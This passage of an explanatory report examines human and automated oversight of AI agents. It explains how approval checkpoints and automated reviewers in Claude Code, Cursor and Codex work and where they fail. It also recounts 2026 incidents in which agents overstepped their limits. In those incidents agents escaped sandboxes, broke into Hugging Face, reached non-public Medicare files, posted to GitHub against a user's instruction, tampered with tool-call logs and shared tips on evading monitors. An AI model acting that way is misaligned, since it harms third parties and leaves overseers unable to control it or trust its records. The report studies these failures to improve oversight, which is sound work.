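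The reviewer needs enough time to obtain that evidence, and the software needs a safe default if she doesn't answer. If the supplier's office is closed until morning, the payment should stay on hold rather than go out after 30 minutes. She also needs the authority to refuse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The software Bhadane and colleagues describe lets the reviewer approve, refuse, ask for missing evidence or pass the case to someone senior, among other options.

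It must also be safe for the agent to pause while it waits for a person's decision. Holding a payment is usually harmless, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a customer database could leave some orders in the old system and some in the new one. Designers should place the checkpoint before such a group of changes begins or after it is complete.

Even a careful reviewer will approve some harmful actions, so the company also needs ways to undo them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and deletions that users can restore. Bhadane and colleagues classify actions as reversible, compensable (a later action can make up for the effect) or irreversible. An action's class can depend on the recipient, since a genuine supplier would probably return an overpayment but a fraudster would not.

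Undoing one action may also leave its consequences in place. If the accountant restores the old account number after step 131, the payment already waiting at the bank may still use the new one. The undo function would have to find and cancel that payment too.

### When the facts change after approval

An approval can be right when the reviewer gives it and wrong by the time the agent acts. Bhadane and colleagues give the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, so the claim now needs a senior reviewer.

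They deal with this by separating the approval from the permission to act on it. The software records the facts, rules and authority behind each approval. If any of them changes, the permission lapses and the software assesses the case again. It checks once more immediately before the action and accepts no new information between that check and the action. Changing a fact back does not restore the old permission, because something may have happened in the meantime.

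On the invoice run, the accountant might approve the €18,400 payment at noon. If the supplier sends a credit note at two, or the account number changes again, her approval should lapse. An unrelated email should not cancel it, or she would have to keep approving the same payment. She may also change her instructions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents with users who add to, revise or withdraw a request partway through, and any of these changes could invalidate an earlier approval.

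Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases through their system. It identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated, held 14 of the actions in time and compensated for one that had already taken effect. The test shows that the mechanism works on these cases, but it doesn't show that the mechanism beats a simple check before payment, because the comparison system was designed never to recheck an approval. Two of the four authors appear to work for a vendor of such software. The system depends on someone recording the event that invalidates an approval, and it cannot stop a payment that bypasses it.

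A simple check of the amount would also have stopped the $7,200 claim. Recording the basis for an approval helps more when the new facts still satisfy the rules. For example, if the supplier replaced one new account with another, the amount would stay the same and the payment would still have an approval on file, even though the accountant had confirmed a different account.

Holding one payment need not stop the whole run. The agent can keep paying other suppliers as long as their payments don't depend on the held one, so the software has to track which payments do. If the same supplier has three more invoices, the software should hold them too, so that the accountant can settle all four in one telephone call. It should also set aside the €18,400, because the agent might otherwise spend it on other bills. If the money isn't set aside and the accountant approves the payment at four o'clock,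 the software will have to check the bank balance again before sending it.

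## Can an automated reviewer take the person's place during the run?

Every checkpoint takes some of the accountant's time, even when the payment is fine. An automated reviewer adds so little burden that it can examine actions nobody would want to stop the run for. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have used "auto mode" by default, in which a model reviews many of the actions that a user would otherwise have to approve. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, although its published evidence comes from Claude Code.

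### How auto mode reviews a tool call

Suppose the invoice agent ran in Claude Code. As Anthropic describes the system, each tool call would go through up to five steps:

1. The harness applies the user's permission rules, which can still block the action or produce a prompt.
2. Actions that only read or search go ahead, as do those that a narrow allow-rule covers.
3. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because developers can usually inspect and undo them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files.
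4. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools such as the bank's. A fast first stage decides only whether to flag the action, and leans towards blocking.
5. If the first stage flags the action, the reviewer reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

The first stage is too cautious to use alone. In tests that Anthropic published in March, it wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions by the company's employees, and adding the second stage cut that to 0.4%. But among 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

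The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for an action, and removes tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. A separate program scans the tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if something looks like an attempt to take control of the agent.

The reviewer would therefore never read the email from step 84. It would have the accountant's instructions, the new account number and the payment, and would have to judge whether she had authorised them. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If she had written only "pay the outstanding invoices", the reviewer might block the change of bank details, but if she had written "update the supplier records and pay the invoices", the change would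 look like part of her request.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent to an action it did not cover. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

Auto mode has more than 20 default rules about what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, relying on code or credentials the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. None of these obviously covers a change to a supplier's bank account, so the company would have to add a rule for it.

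When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, not to work around the block. The agent can often continue without anyone's help. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running unattended and there is no way to ask, Claude Code ends the run.

These limits bring a person back when an agent keeps trying things it should not. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, an agent would need about 5,000 of them to reach 20 false blocks, so false alarms alone will seldom bring a person back. But a harmful payment that the reviewer allows counts towards neither limit.

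### Reviewers in Cursor and Codex

Cursor, another coding tool, has a reviewer that can open and search the project's files before deciding whether to block an action. This helps with a command that runs a script, since the command's text doesn't reveal what the script does. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

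One figure is the share of reviewed actions that were blocked, and the other is the share of chats that were interrupted. If blocks were independent, a chat with 20 reviewed actions would have a 56% chance of at least one block. Far fewer chats than that are interrupted, because most actions never reach the reviewer and the agent often finds another way after a block. Neither figure shows how many of the blocks were correct or how many harmful actions got through.

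Gomes and McPeak tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled actions from Cursor's own developers and on invented dangerous cases, but they don't report how often it missed dangerous actions. They also ran the same cases repeatedly and took inconsistent decisions, such as allowing an action six times and blocking it four times, as a sign that the reviewer's instructions were unclear.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a reviewer called Auto-review, which examines only requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative to four of the refused actions, so a person had to answer three requests instead of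 720. The reviewer also caught 90.3% of invented cases in which agents overstepped their instructions.

| | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Commands, web requests and outside tools, but not edits inside the project | Actions that no allowlist or sandbox covers | Requests to act outside the sandbox |
| What it can read | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The action, the user's request and files it chooses to open | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and their results |
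| When a person returns | After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After some blocks | After three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews |

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer can read tool results, so it might connect the payment at step 131 with the email. But then the forger's text would reach the reviewer as well as the agent. Anthropic accepts the opposite risk, that its reviewer can't tell where an account number came from.

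### Harm in real use

Besides the experiment in which auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, Anthropic looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. All came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

A score of 7 out of 10 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live company database. Among the flagged sessions, harm that the user had not explicitly requested scored 7 or higher in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

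The comparison would be more informative if Anthropic had reported how often its system flagged each kind of session. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the system flagged 1% of the manual ones and 3% of the auto mode ones. By the percentages above, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would be severely harmful. Auto mode would have the higher overall rate of severe harm if the system flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic also gives no session counts, so the sampling error is unknown.

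Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action himself. If many users did this, manual sessions would include more of the work where mistakes can be destructive, and could contain more severe harm even if those users were better reviewers than the software. But auto mode users may leave the agent alone for longer, which would give it more chances to do harm.

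The grading is also a weakness, because the grading model had to decide what the user had asked for, which is the judgement auto mode's reviewer most often gets wrong. If the grader made the same mistake, it would count some of the reviewer's misses as actions the user had requested, making auto mode look safer than it was.

The figures are still evidence against assuming that manual approval must be safer, but they do not show that switching a particular user to auto mode would halve the harm.

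### What outside tests found

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They tested auto mode as it worked in April 2026, soon after Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. They wrote 128 requests that made the purpose clear but not the exact scope. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also holds other people's similarly named jobs.

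The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected things the user had not authorised. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81%. But 51 of those 115 were file edits inside the project, which the reviewer never examines. It missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions it did examine, or 70%. It also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions it examined.

When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the list of files directly. These edits were not attempts to evade the reviewer. Anthropic lets such edits through because developers can review them later. That works for source code but less well for a file that controls a live system. If the company kept its ledger as a file in the agent's project folder, the change of account at step 85 would be an edit of this kind, and the reviewer would not examine it.

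Ji and colleagues say their 81% is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic collected cases from its employees' ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. A model judged which actions were authorised, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository is public, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on a later version. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often the current reviewer fails, but it shows that an ambiguous request can make a reviewer fail even if it does well on ordinary ones.

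Later tests are more favourable. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company working with Anthropic, found that the reviewer missed 7% of synthetic attacks after Anthropic strengthened it, down from 12% before. Anthropic had seen some of these attacks but not others.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether malicious instructions in web pages and other material could take over an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But Anthropic reports that only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against its latest models even with permission checks turned off. The test therefore could show little about how much protection the reviewer added.

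An independent test from October, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), concerns harm that the text of a command does not reveal. One example is a standard command for clearing out old build files. Each project defines what the command does, so it may delete only those files in one project but also delete the source code in another. A reviewer that reads only the command can't determine which will happen.

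On 682 programming tasks with a hidden danger, agents caused harm in 19.7% with no approval system and 14.8% with Claude Code's auto mode. When the researchers hid the harm inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, the rates were 71.6% without approval and 62.7% with auto mode. The researchers ran auto mode's rules and procedure with other companies' models as both agent and reviewer, so these are not the rates a Claude Code customer would experience.

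Their alternative is to run the command in an isolated copy of the project, then give the reviewer a short report of what changed. Inside Claude Code, with the same models, this reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second. With the report, the reviewer also blocked only 1.0% of harmless commands that looked identical to harmful ones, down from 61.8% without it.

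The researchers tested their own system, partly on tasks they had built, but the improvement is large and the reason for it is clear. The system would help the accountant with the ledger but much less with the payment, because a trial run could show the reviewer that €18,400 would go to a particular account but not whether that account belonged to the supplier.

### One action or the whole sequence

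An automated reviewer can know about earlier actions and still judge only the next one. Auto mode's reviewer uses the session's earlier tool calls to work out, for instance, what a script the agent wrote will do, but it decides only whether the current action may go ahead.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that this is not enough for agents that work for hours or days. After pausing an internal model that had got around its restrictions, OpenAI built a monitor that checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can resume the work if the alarm was false.

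In the invoice run, a reviewer that looks at single actions would check whether the agent may pay a known supplier the amount on a real invoice. A monitor that looks at the sequence could trace how the account number got into the ledger, and so connect steps 84, 85 and 131. It could also add up forty reasonable payments and compare the total with the money needed for wages.

It would do this only if someone had told it to look for such things. The invoice agent doesn't bypass any restrictions, so a monitor that looked only for bypassing would find nothing wrong. A pattern also becomes recognisable only after some of the actions have taken effect, as with the research leader's refused students. A company therefore needs to review single actions as well as patterns, so that it can stop a serious action before it happens.

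OpenAI tested its monitor by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and that the remaining misses were all low severity, but gives no numbers. One miss was a command to stop every process the agent had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it ran. If OpenAI rated this miss low severity because of the timeout, the rating partly reflects luck.

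OpenAI also acknowledges that the model might not repeat its earlier behaviour in a recreated situation. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since adjusted them to interrupt users less often. Someone has to decide how much risk to accept with each adjustment.

### The work that remains for people

People still have to set the reviewer's policy. By default, auto mode trusts only the code repository the user is working in. An organisation can add its own websites, storage and internal services, and change what the reviewer blocks. Vorwerck describes a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers separately deny the most dangerous deletion commands.

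Someone also has to check the reviewer for errors, which is hard because only the blocks are visible. At Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May contained a block. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but a reviewer that blocks the wrong actions could equally produce that figure. To find the misses, the company has to look at actions the reviewer allowed. The accountant could keep a file of genuine and fraudulent payments and test the reviewer on it whenever the vendor updates the model or the company changes its policy.

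Few cases reach a person, which should reduce approval fatigue, but those cases may be misleading. Suppose ten of 10,000 reviewed actions are harmful, and the reviewer misses 17% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest. It would block about eight harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. If all 48 came to the accountant, five out of six would be false alarms, and she might learn to overrule the reviewer by habit. Returning most blocked actions to the agent first spares her many of these false alarms. She would never see the two harmful actions that the reviewer missed.

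OpenAI limits what a hasty override can do. In Codex, a user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the approval doesn't extend to similar actions. The reviewer checks the action again with the user's approval as context, and can still refuse if the company's policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of block.

A person also has to be available when the reviewer refers a decision to them. One engineer at Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m., and it finished at 5 a.m. with three proposed code changes. If the reviewer had referred a decision to him at 2 a.m., the agent would have had to wait or stop. That is acceptable for research code, but a company whose agent runs a service overnight may need someone on call.

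Finally, people have to answer for what the agent does. The Gusto engineer who checks live infrastructure by hand told Vorwerck, "you're still responsible for what happens." That is fair to someone who chose the mode knowing its limits, but less fair to an accountant whose software made auto mode the default, because she may never have seen the payment or known what the reviewer could miss. The vendor wrote most of the rules and is the only party that can improve the model, so it should answer for at least some of the errors. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but this protects only users who know which changes are high-stakes.

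### Whether this is still human oversight

One view is that the accountant still oversees the agent through software, because she sets the policy, handles the exceptions and can stop the run. Trębacz and colleagues describe their system as working without "synchronous" human oversight, which implies that people still oversee it at other times. By Baum and Laux's test, she remains on the loop as long as she can intervene before an action takes effect. She often can't, because the harness runs an action as soon as the reviewer allows it.

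The opposing view is that automated review moves human judgement back to the design stage. Nobody who knows about the email at step 84 decides whether the payment at step 131 should go ahead. People made the relevant decisions earlier, when they wrote the policy and chose the model. This view seems more accurate for every action that the reviewer allows without asking anyone. Live oversight remains only for actions that reach a person and for runs that someone is watching.

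An automated reviewer still makes some judgements that its designers didn't make. A permission rule that blocks payments above €5,000 enforces a decision that a person made. But when a reviewer decides whether "pay the outstanding invoices" covers a change of bank details, it settles a question that no person considered before or during the run. This lets the reviewer deal with situations nobody foresaw, but it also means that the company has to test the reviewer to learn how it will decide, because reading the policy isn't enough.

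The company can choose which judgements to delegate to the automated reviewer. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that rules requiring approval take effect before the reviewer does. If the company required approval for changed bank details, step 85 would go to the accountant, whatever the reviewer would have decided, and the software would handle the routine steps.

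## What do the agent incidents of 2026 show?

In most of the agent incidents that became public in 2026, a limit set in the design failed, and nobody responsible for the agent noticed until it had done something it should not have.

In the largest case, which began with a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to have no internet access broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from 11 to 13 July. In June, another OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A third OpenAI agent published its results on GitHub, although it had been told to post them only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers misconfigured tests in which Anthropic's models reached real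 organisations. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes an incident during a training run on 20 September.

| Case | Limit in the design, and whether it held | Who or what noticed | How long that took | Could a person still prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | No internet access and no contact between agents. Both limits failed. | Hugging Face's monitoring, then an OpenAI security alert | Up to three days at Hugging Face, eight at OpenAI | Yes, because OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since May |
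| Medicare statistics, 18 June | The task called for public statistics. The agent also reached non-public files. | OpenAI, reviewing its models' past activity | About eight weeks | No, the agent already had the files |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | The tests should not have touched real organisations. They reached three. | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July | At least three months from the earliest test to disclosure | Yes, by checking the set-up before the run |
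| Post on GitHub | An instruction to use only Slack, and a sandbox. Both failed. | OpenAI | OpenAI closed the post "quickly" | Only in part, because other people had already used the results |
| Training run, 20 September | Restricted internet access. The limit failed. | OpenAI | Before the run had finished | Yes, by stopping the run |

### Three warnings before the breach

In ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, agents try to exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that would block such work in its products because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

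In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes three occasions when staff noticed something wrong. In late May, a team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, responders discovered that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service with tighter limits and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet by just after midnight on 8 July.

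The on-call staff in June had the power to stop the run and knew a good deal about what was happening, but they seem to have misjudged how serious it was. One plausible reason is that a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alert that would be alarming elsewhere may have seemed normal. What they learned also didn't reach the leaders of the July response, who did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Those leaders dealt with a weakness in a piece of software and then restarted the agents that had exploited it.

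Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" these signs. OpenAI largely agrees. It concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, that they should have.

### Eight days to an alert

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account of the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of about nine a minute.

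Hugging Face was the first to notice the breach. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders spread through its systems over a weekend, and software that uses language models to sort security signals flagged them. The company cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

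OpenAI's agents first broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. OpenAI's alert came eight days later, on 19 July, and concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. Staff connected that attack to the Hugging Face break-in only on 20 July. Sources quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* also say that OpenAI noticed well after the threat was contained.

Even after the alert, people were slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created a new administrator account. OpenAI has since introduced a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If someone had applied that rule promptly on 19 July, the runs would have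 stopped about two hours before the agents began reading the secrets. The rule might have helped even more with the genuine alert on 27 June, because it doesn't let responders allow a real problem to continue, provided someone classes the alert as severe.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitors, which read agents' reasoning traces, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It already used such monitors elsewhere but had not turned them on for these tests. The claim benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. Checking the claim was also outside METR's agreed scope. But it is believable, because many of the traces openly described what the agents were doing. One agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." METR found that agents generally recognised that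 the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway, though a few refused.

The action logs were not always reliable. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents had made the record of a tool call differ from what happened. All the examples it saw were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publishing its own. The safest course for an overseer who uses the log to check an agent's reasoning is to keep it where the agent cannot write to it.

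No person could have followed nine messages a minute while also reading the agents' reasoning. Even afterwards, METR had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable". Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. At this scale, people can decide whether to stop a run, but they depend on software to alert them when a decision is needed.

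### Twelve weeks before anyone told Medicare

The agent in the Medicare case was doing ordinary research, looking up public spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. When the normal route did not provide the figures, the agent found another way in and opened internal files, but no individual patient records.

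The access took place on 18 June, or 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government documents released in November to show how slowly the government learned of it. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, about eight weeks later. Another four weeks passed before it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. Staff there saw the email the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

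OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he now thinks it is "better to inform even with partial information". That seems right, because the agency could have closed the weakness in August without knowing why the agent had exploited it. Reviewing the incident afterwards could not undo the access, but a quicker warning would have reduced the risk of somebody else exploiting the same weakness.

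Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. The public record of incidents therefore depends heavily on which companies search their logs and publish what they find. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and reports spending over US$500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites, but the two companies' results are comparable only if they searched equally hard. OpenAI's large share of the cases in the table may partly reflect how much it has searched and disclosed.

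The cases can't show how often oversight fails. When an accountant refuses a fraudulent payment, usually nobody publishes an incident report, so prevented harms rarely appear in the record. A list made up mostly of failures would look much the same whether people caught 10% or 90% of harmful actions.

Several cases also arose in tests rather than ordinary use. In the Hugging Face breach, most of the activity came from a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that customers can use. OpenAI found afterwards that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when it added ChatGPT's instructions and harness. It also found that its automated reviewer would have flagged most of the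 dangerous actions in the runs it checked. These preliminary results, which are OpenAI's own, suggest that the breach illustrates what can happen when a company leaves its safeguards out of internal work, but is weak evidence of how often OpenAI's products misbehave.

The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations to establish which safeguards were active, whether training had reinforced the behaviour and whether the proposed fixes address the cause. METR's work at OpenAI covered none of these questions. METR spent six days on site and concentrated on events from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information, although METR says its report notes any redactions important to its conclusions. The explanations of why staff did not act sooner still come mainly from OpenAI.

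### What an approval prompt would have shown

In the GitHub case, an approval prompt could have shown the user that the agent was about to go against an instruction. The agent was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user wanted the results posted only to Slack, but the agent followed the contest's instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI reports that the agent first spent an hour finding a way past its sandbox. A prompt such as "Publish these results on GitHub?" would have made the conflict clear, but it would have appeared only if the action still went through the harness, which an agent outside its sandbox may be able to avoid.

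In a harder case, ABC News reported that an agent booking a gym class in Australia cancelled another person's place. An approval prompt would have revealed this only if it mentioned the cancellation. If it had asked only whether to book a place in the class, the user would probably have approved it. The person who lost the place would not have seen the prompt either way. A more dependable safeguard would be a gym booking system that doesn't let one customer's agent cancel another customer's place.

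An approval prompt would have been even less likely to help in the Medicare case, because people would expect an agent collecting government statistics to ask to open a file on a government statistics website. The prompt would have had to state that the file was not public, and the harness may have had no way to detect that. There may also have been nobody to ask, because OpenAI's models reached the Australian services during training and evaluation, when agents normally run without a user.

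In the Hugging Face attack, scale as well as content would have made live approval difficult. About 700 agents took part, and many of their actions made sense only as part of a joint effort. If each agent had sent separate approval prompts, either hundreds of reviewers would each have seen a fragment of the attack, or one reviewer would have had far too many prompts to check.

### Interventions that worked

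Some people were able to stop agents, usually because they controlled something the agents needed. Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems by closing off access, without needing to know what the agents were trying to achieve or whose they were. METR's transcripts confirm that the agents lost their connection on 13 July.

In a case reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, the maintainer of an open-source project rejected malicious code from an AI agent. Contributed code has no effect on a project until a maintainer accepts it, so the maintainer was a human in the loop in the strict sense. The check worked even though the maintainer had no control over the agent, but it depended on one person recognising the code as malicious.

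Outsiders had less success when the agents could go elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a little-used German programming wiki as a message board, according to independent researchers called the Nightingale collective. The researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, many of which shared tips on cheating and avoiding monitors. The wiki's moderators had no way to stop the agents' runs, and when they began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted instructions on a backup page so that the others could continue.

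OpenAI could stop its own runs, but it still had to act fast. It closed the GitHub submission quickly, yet at least six later record-setting entries cited the agent's method. This did little damage because the method was an improvement, but leaked customer data would have spread just as easily. After the incident on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the affected training run and announced a pause in other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. This was the clearest difference from June, when staff found agents breaking the rules and let the run continue.

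### Design failures and failures of live oversight

Every incident in the table involved a design failure. Sandboxes or other access limits failed in four cases, and in the fifth, Anthropic had set up its tests incorrectly. The agent that posted to GitHub had also received two conflicting instructions, and nothing ensured that it would follow the user's.

ExploitGym's tasks had a less obvious design flaw. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents had learned to keep trying, and the test gave them no good way to report that a task could not be done. Many already had the answer they needed and continued the attack only because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got it. Better tasks and a safe way to give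 up might have prevented much of the trouble without live supervision.

Failures of live oversight are harder to count, because in several cases nobody was trying to supervise the agent as it worked. As far as the published accounts show, nobody ignored an alarm in the Medicare case. The Hugging Face breach is the only case with clear evidence that people saw a problem in time, could have stopped it and did not. The other cases don't show whether a person watching the agent would have stopped the problem.

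OpenAI's oversight was also uneven. On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to Hugging Face, it also reported on a different long-running model. It had used a new trajectory monitor on that model since restoring staff access several weeks earlier, and reported no serious circumvention in that time. But it had not applied comparable monitoring to tests in which agents practised breaking into computers. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing.

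The week of 5 July gives the best comparison of the two kinds of oversight. Responders improved the design by fixing the weaknesses they had found, but agents got past the new limits within about a day of the tests resuming. The responders could not have foreseen the next weakness, which nobody yet knew about, but they knew that the agents had repeatedly attacked the system around them. Keeping the tests stopped until someone understood why would have prevented the breach.
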